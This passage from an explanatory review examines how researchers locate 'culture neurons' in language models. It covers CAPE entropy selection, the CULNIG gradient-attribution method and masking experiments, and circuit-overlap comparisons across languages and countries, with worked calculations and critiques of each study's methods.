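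This matters only if many neurons lie near the cut-off, and in at least one of the four models they do. When Gurgurov and colleagues widened LAPE's cut-off to 5 per cent, their Danish set in Llama-3.1-8B grew nearly eightfold, to more than 3,000 neurons. They compared 21 languages, so the figures don't apply exactly to a comparison of six. Still, the subtraction could miss thousands of neurons that respond mainly to Danish, and a culture's whole set in this model contains only several hundred. Repeating the subtraction with the 5 per cent language set, and then masking the remaining neurons, would show how much of the effect remains.

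The fact that LAPE did not select a neuron is weak evidence that the neuron carries cultural information, because selection depends on its rank among all the others, as the example in the table shows. Some neurons on the border may well still carry cultural information.

### Why the totals are so regular

Namazifard and Galke identified 3,523 of the 352,256 MLP neurons in Llama-2-7b as culture neurons, 4,588 of 458,752 in Llama-3.1-8b, and 7,373 of 737,280 in Gemma-3-12b. Each total is 1 per cent, rounded to the nearest neuron, which is the proportion they say they aimed for. The totals therefore don't measure how much of a model is devoted to culture. Llama-2-7b learned mostly from English text, yet it yields the same proportion of culture neurons as a model built for many languages. A model with no knowledge of any of the six cultures would also yield 1 per cent, provided that enough of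 its neurons were active.

The total for Qwen2.5-7b, 1,004, is 1 per cent of the 100,352 neurons that the appendix lists for it, or 3,584 in each of its 28 layers. The other three models have 11,008 to 15,360 per layer. But 3,584 is the length of Qwen's residual stream vector, and its MLP has 18,944 neurons per layer. Either the search covered less than a fifth of the MLP or the 1 per cent was calculated from the wrong total. The Qwen results therefore deserve less weight until someone checks them.

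The fixed total also affects comparisons between cultures. Namazifard and Galke found more culture neurons for Persian and Danish than for English and suggest that models use more capacity for languages with fewer resources. But with a fixed total, Persian could have more culture neurons than each of the other five simply because its script makes its neurons easy to tell apart from theirs.

The 56.7 per cent figure also depends on the two cut-offs. Widening the language cut-off can only move neurons from the pure set to the compound set, so the pure share would fall, and narrowing it would raise the share. The paper gives no reason for choosing 1 per cent other than the practice of earlier work.

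### Neurons that the score cannot find

Namazifard and Galke also report that no neuron was in the pure sets of all six cultures, and conclude that cultural representations are highly specific. The method makes any other result practically impossible, because CAPE keeps only the neurons with the lowest entropy. A neuron that responds to advice about how to treat guests, whether in Tehran or Copenhagen, might fire equally often on all six cultures' texts. It would then have the maximum entropy, 1.79, and CAPE would exclude it.

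A less even neuron has little chance either. LAPE assigns a neuron to every language on which it reaches a minimum level of activity, and in LLaMA-2 70B that level was about half of all tokens. Suppose CAPE assigns neurons to cultures in the same way, with the minimum at exactly half. To belong to all six cultures, a neuron must fire on between 50 and 100 per cent of the tokens in each. Its entropy is lowest when it fires on every token for two of the cultures and on half the tokens for the other four. The two cultures then have shares of 0.25 each and the four have 0.125 each:

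2 × 0.25 × ln 4 + 4 × 0.125 × ln 8 ≈ 1.73

No combination of firing rates in that range gives a lower value. Such a neuron would be selected only if 99 per cent of the model's neurons were active almost equally across the six cultures. The intersection is therefore empty because the method selects unevenly active neurons, and this does not show whether models have neurons that help with many cultures. Yamamoto and colleagues, who rank neurons by their effect on answers, do report such neurons.

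The score is also badly suited to finding individual facts. Yamamoto and colleagues note that nearly every token of a Danish text is in Danish, but only some carry cultural content. Suppose a neuron helps the model recall how Iranians drink tea. It might fire on 3 per cent of the tokens in the Persian portion of MUREL and on 0.1 per cent of those in each other portion. Its entropy is 0.64, lower than that of the Danish neuron in the table above, so it would be a strong candidate by entropy alone. But a rule that requires neurons to fire on anywhere near half of all tokens would exclude it. If CAPE keeps this rule from LAPE, it favours neurons that fire on most words of a culture's text, as one would expect a language neuron to do.

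### An attempt to repeat the result

Yamamoto and colleagues ran the published code on MUREL using gemma-3-12b-it, the version of Gemma-3-12b that Google trained further to follow instructions. They report these counts (the last column is calculated from the two before it):

| Culture | Language neurons (LAPE) | Culture neurons (CAPE) | Pure culture neurons | Pure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 914 | 412 | 60 | 15% |
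| German | 1,087 | 477 | 80 | 17% |
| Russian | 1,157 | 810 | 221 | 27% |
| Persian | 1,115 | 718 | 264 | 37% |
| English | 773 | 1,059 | 644 | 61% |
| Chinese | 2,440 | 3,897 | 2,462 | 63% |

Overall, 3,731 of the 7,373 culture neurons (51 per cent) are pure, not far from the original 56.7 per cent. But two-thirds of these are Chinese. If each culture counts equally, the average share is 37 per cent, and for Danish and German the subtraction removes almost everything. The order of the cultures also differs from the pattern Namazifard and Galke describe, since English has more culture neurons here than Danish or Persian.

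Masking the language neurons raised perplexity most on the matching text, and so did masking the full culture sets. The replication agrees with the original on both results. Masking the pure neurons, however, had little effect on any text, and the small effects were not concentrated on text from the matching culture. This is unsurprising for Danish, which has only 60 pure neurons, fewer than one in 12,000. Set size can't explain the Chinese result, since there are 2,462 pure Chinese neurons, more than all the Chinese language neurons.

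The team also tested the masked model on BLEnD, CulturalBench and NormAd, which cover everyday facts and etiquette, using only the cultures each shares with MUREL. For BLEnD, these are China, Iran, Britain and the United States. None of the masked sets (language, culture or pure) changed the scores significantly, but masking 2,667 neurons that the team's own method had identified for China in the same model did lower scores on questions about China.

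Yamamoto and colleagues tentatively conclude that most of the neurons CAPE finds are language neurons. All their benchmark questions were in English, and masking affected English text the least in the perplexity tests. If the masked neurons are language neurons, a model without its Persian ones should still be able to answer an English question about Iranian breakfasts, and it did. Namazifard and Galke describe the pure neurons as encoding culture independently of language. If they were right, masking the pure Persian neurons should have made at least some difference to English questions about Iran. The model might also store some knowledge about Iran that it can use only when processing Persian text. English questions would not reveal the loss of that knowledge, but it would depend on language and so would not fit their description.

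The replicators' explanation fits the compound neurons better than the pure ones. If the 2,462 pure Chinese neurons were language neurons that LAPE had narrowly missed, masking them should have raised perplexity on Chinese text at least moderately, but it barely did. Perhaps these neurons fire selectively on Chinese text but contribute little to the output. Similarly, perplexity hardly changed when Verma and colleagues altered the neurons that respond to Hindi in both alphabets.

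Despite their dispute about depth, the two teams agree on where the neurons are. The replication also found the pure Chinese neurons mostly in the deeper layers. CAPE does select neurons near the output, but for this model the replication found no sign that they hold knowledge about a culture. Their position is therefore poor evidence about where such knowledge is stored.

Differences between the two studies could explain the conflicting results. Namazifard and Galke used the base model, gemma-3-12b-pt, while Yamamoto and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version, and tuning may have changed which neurons matter or moved some of them across the cut-off. Yamamoto and colleagues mention this and add that settings such as the length of the input texts may have differed. Neither difference easily explains why the language and culture sets behaved as expected in the tuned model while the pure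 set did not. But the replication covers only one of the four models, and the 76.3 per cent figure is for Llama-3.1-8b, which nobody has retested in this way. Yamamoto and colleagues were also proposing a competing method, so a check by a third team would be more informative than either result alone.

As of June 2026, the paper's discussion page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers, had no comments. Running the same code on gemma-3-12b-pt would settle whether instruction tuning is the cause. This would take little computing, since all the original experiments together took at most 280 hours on a single graphics processor.

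## Finding the neurons that change answers to cultural questions

Yamamoto and colleagues select neurons by their effect on the model's answers, rather than by how often they fire, as CAPE does. Their method, CULNIG (Culture Neuron Identification Pipeline with Gradient-based Scoring), estimates how much the probability of the right answer to a cultural question would fall without a given neuron. It requires questions with known answers, and the team used BLEnD's multiple-choice questions, all in English. They used questions about food, work and sport to find the neurons, and questions about education, family and holidays to test them.

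### Estimating the effect of one neuron

The team approximates the effect of masking each neuron, because masking them one at a time and asking every question would take some 14 billion runs. The model, gemma-3-12b-it, has about 1.13 million neurons, counting attention units, and the identification set has 12,701 questions.

Let P(u) be the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation at one token is u, and let ū be its actual activation. Masking the neuron at that token lowers the probability by P(ū) − P(0). If P is roughly a straight line between 0 and ū, its slope at ū is enough to estimate P(0):

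P(0) ≈ P(ū) + (0 − ū) × P′(ū)

P(ū) − P(0) ≈ ū × P′(ū)

The score is therefore the activation times the gradient of the answer's probability. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.03 scores 0.06, so masking it should lower the probability from, say, 0.70 to about 0.64. A negative score means the neuron lowers the probability of the right answer. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all neurons, and scoring a whole model took at most four hours.

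A question has dozens of tokens, and each neuron has a score at each token. CULNIG keeps only the neuron's highest score, because few of the tokens carry cultural content. In the question about British preschool snacks, these might be "snack" and "UK". Taking the maximum departs from the derivation above. Masking a neuron for the whole question removes it at every token, so the first-order estimate of the effect is the sum of its scores. A neuron that scores 0.06 at one token, −0.02 at three others and zero at the rest has a maximum of 0.06 but a sum of zero.

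Taking the maximum over tokens nevertheless worked much better than taking the mean. When Yamamoto and colleagues masked the 8,151 neurons selected using the mean, gemma-3-12b-it's BLEnD accuracy fell only from 64.2 to 59.5 per cent. Masking a slightly smaller set selected using the maximum lowered it to 37.9 per cent. The linear estimate is therefore a poor guide to the effect of masking thousands of neurons at once, and the evidence for CULNIG's neurons comes more from the masking tests than from the mathematics behind the score.

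CULNIG selects several thousand neurons, and there is also some doubt about which ones belong on a list that long. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses a related score on a grammar task, but only to find candidates for causal tests. Two versions of the score shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024.

To combine the questions, the team multiplies each score by the probability the model gave to the right answer, and adds up the results. The reasoning is that a confident right answer is better evidence of knowledge than a lucky guess. But the gradient already depends on confidence. If a neuron adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the right answer, its score is proportional to P(1 − P), because a probability near 1 has little room to rise. After weighting, its contribution is proportional to P²(1 − P), which is largest when P is two-thirds:

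| Probability of the right answer | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P²(1 − P) | 0.047 | 0.148 | 0.081 | 0.010 |

A question the model answers with 99 per cent confidence therefore counts for less than one where it gives four options roughly equal probability. CULNIG mostly finds neurons for facts that the model gets right, but without high confidence.

### Removing neurons for other jobs

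Many neurons that raise the probability of the right answer have nothing to do with culture, and some help the model read a list of options and return a letter. To remove these, the team scores every neuron again on the same options and instructions with the question deleted, then subtracts this score from the original. Without this step, masking does more damage to other abilities. In gemma-3-12b-it, accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of general knowledge about the world, fell to 70.1 per cent without the step, compared with 75.1 per cent with it, even though fewer neurons were masked without the step.

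However, the subtraction can leave most of the score of a neuron that only helps the model return a letter. Suppose such a neuron's score is half the probability of the right answer. With the question present, that probability might be 0.8, so the neuron scores 0.4, or 0.32 after weighting. With the question deleted, the model has to guess, so the probability is 0.25 and the weighted score is about 0.03. Subtracting 0.03 from 0.32 leaves nine-tenths of the score. The control also contains no question, so it can't remove neurons that help the model understand questions in general.

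Other neurons may just detect the name of a country, since every BLEnD question contains one. To identify these neurons, the team used ChatGPT to help write a reading test called CountryRC. In one passage, Matthew applies for internships in two countries, hears back from only one and works there over the summer. The model is then asked which country he went to. To answer, it has to follow a country's name through the text, but it doesn't need to know anything about the country. CULNIG discards the neurons in the top 1 per cent on this test.

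The effect of this filter varied between models. The published totals imply that it removed about 70 of 8,159 candidates in gemma-3-12b-it, 335 of 7,782 in Microsoft's phi-4, and 713 of 4,981 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the team masked the unfiltered sets, accuracy on CountryRC stayed near 100 per cent in gemma-3-12b-it but fell to 0.1 per cent in phi-4 and to zero in Llama. Each question has four options, so a model that had only lost track of the country names would still get about a quarter right by guessing. A score of zero suggests that the model either gave no valid answer or consistently chose a wrong one. In phi-4 and Llama, the filter may therefore have removed neurons needed to answer any question, as well as detectors of country names.

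These steps produce the culture-general neurons. To find neurons for one country, the team scores each neuron on that country's questions alone, takes the top 0.3 per cent and applies the CountryRC filter. It then compares the neuron's score for the country with its scores for all 16 countries and regions in BLEnD:

z = (score for the country − mean over 16) / standard deviation over 16

A neuron stays in a country's set if its z for that country is at least 0.5. For example, suppose a neuron scores 0.60 on Mexico, 0.40 on Spain and 0.10 on each of the other 14 countries. The mean is 2.4 / 16 = 0.15. The squared deviations add up to 0.45² + 0.25² + 14 × 0.05² = 0.30, so the standard deviation is √(0.30 / 16), or about 0.137. This gives a z of 0.45 / 0.137 = 3.3 for Mexico and 0.25 / 0.137 = 1.8 for Spain. Both are above 0.5, so the neuron can belong to both sets.

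| Invented neuron | Mean | Standard deviation | z for a high-scoring country | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 on Mexico, 0.40 on Spain, 0.10 on 14 others | 0.15 | 0.137 | 3.3 (Mexico), 1.8 (Spain) | Yes, for both |
| 0.40 on 12 countries, 0.10 on 4 | 0.325 | 0.130 | 0.58 | Yes, for all 12 |
| 0.40 on 13 countries, 0.10 on 3 | 0.344 | 0.117 | 0.48 | No |

The cut-off is lenient enough to keep a neuron that is equally useful for three-quarters of the countries. If a neuron were equally useful for all 16 and its scores differed only by normally distributed noise, z would still exceed 0.5 for about five of them. "Culture-specific" in CULNIG therefore means that a neuron is somewhat more useful for a country than for the average country.

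### Masking the culture-general neurons

The table shows the model's accuracy in per cent with no neurons masked, with the culture-general neurons masked, and with the same number of random neurons masked (averaged over ten draws). Guessing would score 25 on BLEnD and 20 on CommonsenseQA.

| Model | Neurons masked | BLEnD: original | Culture | Random | CommonsenseQA: original | Culture | Random |
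|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12b-it | 8,087 | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 | 79.7 | 75.1 | 79.2 |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 14,273 | 61.4 | 40.0 | 62.2 | 80.9 | 79.3 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7,340 | 66.0 | 35.8 | 65.5 | 81.8 | 75.2 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4,268 | 60.2 | 32.2 | 57.8 | 76.7 | 52.0 | 72.8 |
| phi-4 | 7,447 | 63.9 | 35.1 | 63.3 | 80.4 | 70.6 | 78.9 |
| Falcon3-10B-Instruct | 9,282 | 58.0 | 35.5 | 57.6 | 79.7 | 71.9 | 78.9 |

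In gemma-3-12b-it, masking the neurons removed two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing on BLEnD. Across the six models, the loss ranged from 59 to 80 per cent, and it occurred on topics not used to find the neurons. CulturalBench scores also fell, from 78.1 to 62.0 in gemma-3-12b-it. The effects on etiquette and survey values were smaller.

Scores on two tests of sentence meaning changed little in gemma-3-12b-it. Accuracy fell from 75.4 to 72.8 per cent on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and rose slightly on MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases. But accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell significantly further than with random neurons in five of the six models. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that CommonsenseQA contains some cultural questions, such as which island country ferrets are popular in (Great Britain). These questions could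 explain a drop of four or five points. Scoring the cultural and non-cultural questions separately would show whether they do.

It is much less plausible for Llama, whose CommonsenseQA accuracy fell by 25 points, compared with only about four under random masking. Llama's QNLI accuracy also fell, from 64.4 to 48.6 per cent, slightly below chance, but scores under random masking varied so much that the difference isn't statistically significant. In this model, the selected neurons clearly support more than cultural knowledge.

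A few neurons with very general functions could be responsible. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for neurons that stay highly active on general, mathematical, coding and multilingual prompts alike. They found 90 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, out of more than a million. Setting those 90 to zero reduced the model's scores to zero on all four kinds of task. Setting 90 random neurons to zero lowered its accuracy on a broad knowledge test only from 71.3 to 70.6 per cent, and even much larger random sets didn't cause the same collapse.

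CULNIG multiplies by activation, which favours highly active neurons, and the subtraction described above may not remove all of them. Llama's culture-general set can't contain all the neurons that Ji and colleagues found, because the model still answers questions when the set is masked. It may contain a few of them, or other neurons that are moderately important to many tasks. Nobody has compared the two sets. Ji and colleagues found similar neurons in smaller Gemma and Qwen models, so the existence of such neurons does not by itself explain why Llama reacted so differently.

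The finding also shows the limits of a random control. A random draw of 4,268 neurons will usually miss the few that the whole model depends on, while a method that ranks neurons by effect may well find them. A better comparison would use the same score to select the same number of neurons using non-cultural questions, then test whether masking them lowers performance on BLEnD as much.

Yamamoto and colleagues report that culture-general neurons make up less than 1 per cent of the total. As with CAPE, this figure largely reflects the chosen cut-off, here the top 1 per cent of MLP neurons and 0.2 per cent of attention neurons. The team also tested a wider MLP cut-off of 3 per cent in gemma-3-12b-it, which added almost 15,000 neurons. BLEnD accuracy fell by another 2.6 points and CommonsenseQA accuracy by another 5.9, so the added neurons were no more important to BLEnD than to general knowledge.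 This is decent evidence that the most specifically cultural neurons in that model rank near the top. They used the same cut-offs for Llama, where narrower ones may be more appropriate.

### Neurons for single countries

The team found a separate set of neurons for each of eight countries and masked one set at a time. Each time, it ranked all 16 countries and regions by how far their BLEnD scores fell, with 1 for the largest drop. The ranks below are averages over the six models.

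| Neurons for | Number in gemma-3-12b-it | Number in Llama-3.1-8B | Rank of the country itself | Next most affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2,667 | 471 | 1.00 | Spain 3.67, Azerbaijan 5.67 |
| Indonesia | 2,569 | 782 | 1.17 | West Java 2.00, Nigeria 7.00 |
| Iran | 2,948 | 549 | 3.50 | Indonesia 4.00, Azerbaijan 4.83 |
| Mexico | 2,756 | 373 | 1.17 | Spain 3.83, Indonesia 4.00 |
| South Korea | 2,101 | 678 | 1.00 | China 4.33, Indonesia 5.33 |
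| Spain | 2,655 | 540 | 2.00 | UK 3.17, Mexico 4.33 |
| UK | 2,977 | 345 | 1.17 | Spain 3.17, USA 5.17 |
| USA | 3,041 | 470 | 1.67 | UK 5.67, Indonesia and Mexico 6.33 |

On average, masking the neurons found for a country lowered that country's scores the most. This is the strongest evidence that CULNIG can distinguish between cultures, since masking neurons that merely supported question answering would not be expected to affect Mexico most when the team had looked for Mexico's neurons. The result is weakest for Iran, where an average rank of 3.50 means that other countries sometimes lost more. In Llama, masking the Indonesian neurons lowered BLEnD scores for every country, and the team suspects that some of these neurons help with the task itself.

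The number of neurons in a set is weak evidence of how much a model knows. Each set starts with 0.3 per cent of the model's neurons, about 3,390 in gemma-3-12b-it, and its final size depends on how many the filters remove. The filters kept 62 to 90 per cent in that model, compared with 18 to 40 per cent in Llama. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that models have more dedicated neurons for South Korea than for other countries. South Korea has the largest set in four of the six models, but the smallest in gemma-3-12b-it.

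They also conclude that related cultures share neurons. The clearest case is Indonesia and West Java, but West Java is part of Indonesia. Masking Mexico's neurons affected Spain most after Mexico itself, as one would expect from their common language and history. But it affected Indonesia, which has no obvious connection with Mexico, almost as much as Spain. Masking China's neurons also affected Spain most after China itself. When South Korea's neurons were masked, North Korea ranked only sixth, at 6.50, behind Spain and Mexico.

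When the team grouped countries by language or region, members of the same group always had a higher average rank than outsiders, but some differences were tiny. For Indonesia's neurons, other Asian countries and regions averaged 8.97 and the rest averaged 9.00. Without West Java, the Asian average would be 10.14, so the neurons would appear to affect Asia less than other parts of the world.

Part of this pattern may come from the scores themselves. If the model is already close to guessing on a country's questions, its score there can't fall far, so that country can't rank high however many neurons it shares. The wrong options in BLEnD can also lower scores. If a question about Spain offers the Mexican answer as a wrong option, a model that no longer associates that answer with Mexico may choose it for Spain, even if it has lost nothing about Spain. The lenient z-score cut-off adds to the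 overlap by admitting shared neurons. Using a stricter cut-off and measuring drops relative to each country's original advantage over guessing would give a better estimate of how much related cultures have in common.

### Shallow to middle layers

Gemma-3-12b-it has 48 layers, numbered from 0. The MLPs in layers 7 and 9 to 14 contain 3,880 of its 8,087 culture-general neurons, or 48 per cent. The layer 13 MLP has the most, with 785. There are none in the MLPs of layers 41 and 43 or in most attention modules from layer 27 upwards. The other five models also have most of their culture-general neurons in what the team calls shallow to middle MLP layers. The neurons for China in gemma-3-12b-it have a similar distribution.

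However, layers 7 to 14 are all in the first third of the model, and the three-stage account would put knowledge about a culture in the middle third. Either the stages begin earlier in this model or some cultural recall takes place before the middle stage. Language neurons are distributed differently, at least in some models. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) finds them mainly in the earliest and latest layers, both with LAPE and with its own method.

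The location of the "culture neurons" depends on how one combines attribution scores across tokens, even with the same model and questions. Using the mean selected neurons mostly in very shallow and very deep MLP layers, the opposite of the main result. Masking those neurons had little effect, so the main result is better supported.

Other methods find cultural effects in later layers. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, gave models false statements about a country's etiquette and tried to predict from the models' internal states which statements they would resist. In Gemma-3-12B, knowing the country began to improve the predictions at layers 18 to 22. This result is compatible with CULNIG's, because Arif and colleagues examined the token at which the answer begins, whereas CULNIG takes whichever token gives the highest score. A model could retrieve a fact in layer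 13 while processing the question and pass it to the answer position several layers later.

*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) reports an even later peak. It copied internal states between prompts about the mythologies of different cultures in 18 open models. Copying was most likely to switch the model's preferred name to the other culture's when done in the last quarter of the layers. But a state this late may already contain the chosen name, so copying it may transfer the answer without showing where the model retrieved it.

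### One neuron and many questions

A neuron for Iran could work in at least two ways. It might act as a switch that makes the rest of the model answer for Iran, in which case it should help with nearly every Iranian question. Or it might contribute specific information and help with only a few. Yamamoto and colleagues examined the scores of individual neurons in gemma-3-12b-it on questions where the model gave the right answer a probability above one half.

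The top-scoring neuron for Iran, in MLP layer 8, had a positive score on only 38 per cent of the Iranian questions. It also scored high on questions about Azerbaijan. The top neuron for South Korea, in MLP layer 13, also scored high on questions about North Korea. The top culture-general neuron, an attention unit in layer 15, had a positive score on 29 per cent of all questions, across different topics and countries. The figures were similar for neurons in the middle and at the bottom of the culture-general ranking.

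The team concludes that these neurons encode pieces of knowledge and not a general signal about which culture to use. The evidence counts against a single neuron that gives this signal on every question, but many neurons, each active in different contexts, could still provide it together, and the team plotted only a handful of neurons. The 38 per cent may also be too low, because when a model is almost certain of an answer, the gradient is tiny and can round to zero. A positive score also doesn't show what the neuron represents. In *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Zou, Jiao and Hu object that single neurons often mix cultural knowledge with responses to particular words. A neuron that helps with Iran and Azerbaijan might respond to something common in both countries, or to a word that occurs in questions about both.

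### English questions only

CULNIG avoids CAPE's main difficulty by using only English questions to find the neurons. A neuron that processes English should be about equally useful for questions about Mexico and China, so it shouldn't be specific to either. But using one language doesn't show that the neurons are independent of language. A neuron that responds to Spanish words, including dish names in English text, could help with questions about both Mexico and Spain. The neurons found for Iran might also help only when the questions are in English.

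The team tested the culture-general neurons in other languages, using BLEnD's short-answer questions in each country's own language. The models had to write an answer, which counted as correct if it included an answer the human annotators had given.

| Model | Original | Culture-general neurons masked | Random neurons masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12b-it | 51.1 | 42.8 | 49.1 |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 57.7 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
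| Qwen3-14B | 47.7 | 36.0 | 46.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.9 | 20.6 | 39.4 |
| phi-4 | 48.0 | 36.0 | 47.8 |
| Falcon3-10B-Instruct | 28.4 | 23.4 | 26.9 |

Neurons found with English questions therefore also matter when the question is in Persian or Korean, which is good evidence that models use some of the same neurons for cultural questions in several languages. In gemma-3-12b-it, though, masking them lowered the score by only 6 points more than masking random neurons did, compared with 26 points on the English multiple-choice questions. The model may rely partly on different neurons in other languages, or the drop may be smaller because these questions require a written answer instead of a choice among four options. BLEnD has the same short-answer questions in English, so testing the masked model on them would distinguish between these explanations.

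The published tests in other languages cover only the culture-general neurons. The single-country sets have been tested only in English, so it is unknown whether masking the 2,948 neurons for Iran would make gemma-3-12b-it worse at answering an Iranian's question in Persian about breakfast.

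## Varying the question's language and the country separately

To find out whether a neuron responds to the Korean language or to Korea, researchers can ask every question about every country in every language. Statisticians call this a crossed design. Two countries and two languages give four versions of a question such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in South Korea?" The table shows how strongly three hypothetical units (neurons or features) would respond to each version.

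| Version of the question | Language unit | Culture unit | Joint unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Korean, about South Korea | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In Korean, about the United States | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| In English, about South Korea | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| In English, about the United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The joint unit is active only when the question is both in Korean and about South Korea. It might hold facts that the model learned from Korean text and can use only when it is processing Korean. Researchers can detect such a unit from the interaction, which is the effect of changing the country in Korean minus the same effect in English:

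interaction = (Korean, South Korea − Korean, US) − (English, South Korea − English, US)

This is 0 for the language unit and the culture unit, and 1 for the joint unit.

If each culture's text is in its own language, as in Namazifard and Galke's data, only the first and last rows are available, and all three units look the same. Yamamoto and colleagues used only English questions to find their neurons, so they had only the last two rows. Those rows distinguish the culture unit from the language unit, but the joint unit is inactive in both, so their method, CULNIG, would miss it.

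As in English-only tests, a unit that merely detects South Korea's name would still look like the culture unit.

### Comparing circuits across languages and countries

Cho, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Language over Content*, applied the full design to seven countries: South Korea, North Korea, the United States, Britain, Spain, Mexico and China. They took 50 questions from BLEnD and translated each country's version into the languages of all seven countries, counting national varieties of English, Korean and Spanish as separate languages. This produced 49 question sets. GPT-4o wrote the translations and another model checked them. They also turned each question into an unfinished statement, such as "The most famous football player in the UK is", for the base version of Gemma 2 2B to complete.

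They then traced the circuit behind each completion, meaning the features that contributed to the next token and the connections between them. The features came from transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using only a few active features at a time. Each connection has a weight, and the absolute weights in a circuit add up to one. The team compared circuits by weighted Jaccard similarity:

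J = Σ min(a, b) / Σ max(a, b)

Here a and b are the weights of the same connection in the two circuits, and a missing connection has weight zero. If two circuits share a total weight m, J is m / (2 − m). An overlap of 0.02 therefore means they share about 4 per cent of their weight, and an overlap of 0.60 means 75 per cent.

| What differs between the two questions | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Language (any two of Korean, English, Spanish and Chinese) | 0.01–0.03 |
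| Country | 0.04–0.60 |
| South or North Korean | 0.06–0.38 |
| Spanish of Spain or Mexico | 0.66–0.70 |
| American or British English | 0.89–0.97 |

The lowest overlap between two countries in one language exceeds the highest overlap between clearly different languages. Cho and colleagues conclude that the model stores cultural understanding mainly in language-dependent paths.

That conclusion goes further than the measurement supports. A Korean question and its English translation have different tokens, and their answers usually do too, so the features that process the question and produce the answer have to differ. The measure also counts a connection as shared only if the features at both ends are the same. Suppose the two circuits share only one feature, for South Korean football. If Korean-specific features lead into and out of it in one circuit, and English-specific features do so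 in the other, the circuits share no connections and the overlap is zero.

A low overlap is therefore compatible with a small shared middle stage. If a fifth of each circuit's weight were on connections between shared features, the overlap would be 0.2 / 1.8, or about 0.11, several times what the team found. Separate figures for the middle layers would be more informative than these whole-circuit totals.

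### The two Koreas

Cho and colleagues found that the circuits for South and North Korea overlapped by only 0.10 when the questions were in South Korean and 0.04 when they were in North Korean. In English, Spanish and Chinese, the overlap was 0.44 to 0.57. The team suggests that the model's internal mechanisms reflect the Koreas' unusual political situation, but says that the reason for the pattern is unclear.

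The length of the countries' names might explain it. In each language, the published overlaps divide the seven countries into groups, with high overlap inside a group and low overlap between groups:

| Question language | Groups of countries | Within groups | Between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| American English | South Korea, North Korea, US, UK / Spain, Mexico, China | 0.30–0.56 | 0.15–0.19 |
| Spanish (Spain) | South Korea, North Korea, UK / US / Spain, Mexico, China | 0.36–0.60 | 0.14–0.27 |
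| South Korean | North Korea, US, UK, China / South Korea, Spain, Mexico | 0.30–0.59 | 0.04–0.10 |

These groups are odd if the overlap measures culture. In Spanish, for example, Britain overlaps more with both Koreas than with the United States. But the groups match the lengths of the countries' names. In Spanish, *Corea del Sur*, *Corea del Norte* and *el Reino Unido* have three words each, *Estados Unidos* has two, and the other names have one. In English, the names in the first group have two words, counting "the" in "the UK", and those in the second have one. In Korean, the names in the first group have two syllables, those of Spain and Mexico have three, and South Korea's formal name, *Daehan Minguk*, has four.

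If the comparison depends on where in the sentence a feature is active, a longer country name would shift everything after it, and identical connections would no longer match. The two Koreas would then overlap much more in English and Spanish, where their names are equally long, than in Korean. This is a conjecture, since Cho and colleagues don't report token counts. It fits the Chinese results less well. There, the United States and China form one group and the other five countries form another, which includes Britain even though its name has two characters, like those of the United States and China. Repeating the comparison with names of equal token length would test the conjecture. Until then, the differences between countries within a language are poor evidence about culture. The cross-language figures may also be too low, because translations rarely have the same number of tokens.

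The study has other limitations. Gemma 2 2B is a small model, and the paper doesn't report how many of the statements it completed correctly. A circuit that leads to a wrong answer is little evidence of where the model stores cultural knowledge. The translations may also have introduced differences in wording, and wording matters, since switching between two varieties of Spanish lowered the overlap to about 0.68. Comparing two English paraphrases of the same question would show how much overlap to expect when neither the language nor the country changes. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they did not intervene on the circuits, so it is unknown which features the answers depend on.

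### Answers are often better in the matching language

A crossed design can also show whether a model answers questions about a country better in that country's language. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, extended BLEnD's short-answer questions to test this, with 500 questions for each combination of language and country. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, had these scores:

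| | About the United States | About China |
|---|---|---|
| In English | 83 | 70 |
| In Chinese | 82 | 76 |

The model scored higher on questions about the United States than on questions about China in both languages. Switching from English to Chinese raised its score on China by 6 points and lowered its score on the United States by 1, so the interaction is 7 points. Ying and colleagues call this interaction cultural-linguistic synergy. Averaged over eight models, asking about China in Chinese instead of English added 8.8 points, and asking about Indonesia in Indonesian added 15.7. But asking about Iran in Persian lowered the score by 0.95 points, which the team attributes to models such as Bloomz-7B, which was trained on little or no Persian.

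*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), a more recent exception, tested eight models on multiple-choice questions in English, in Igbo and in a mixture of the two. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell only 1.1 points when the questions moved away from English, but AfriqueQwen 14B's fell about 25 points from 99.5 per cent. These models had the cultural information, or could at least pick out the right option, but could not make full use of it in Igbo.

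Some of the advantage that Ying and colleagues found could come from the scoring. They translated both the questions and the accepted answers, and a local dish can have several English names. A model that writes "spicy rice cakes" for *tteokbokki* might be marked wrong in English, even though it would have been marked right in Korean.

The language of a question may also suggest a country to the model. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, found that the language of a query changes the cultural context in answers to open-ended questions. In Arif and colleagues' experiments, naming the United States changed three models' internal states less than naming any other country did, as if the United States were already the default. If asking about China in English pulls answers towards American customs more than asking in Chinese does, questions asked in Chinese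 will get better answers even if the model can retrieve the same facts in English.

### Separating fluency from access to knowledge

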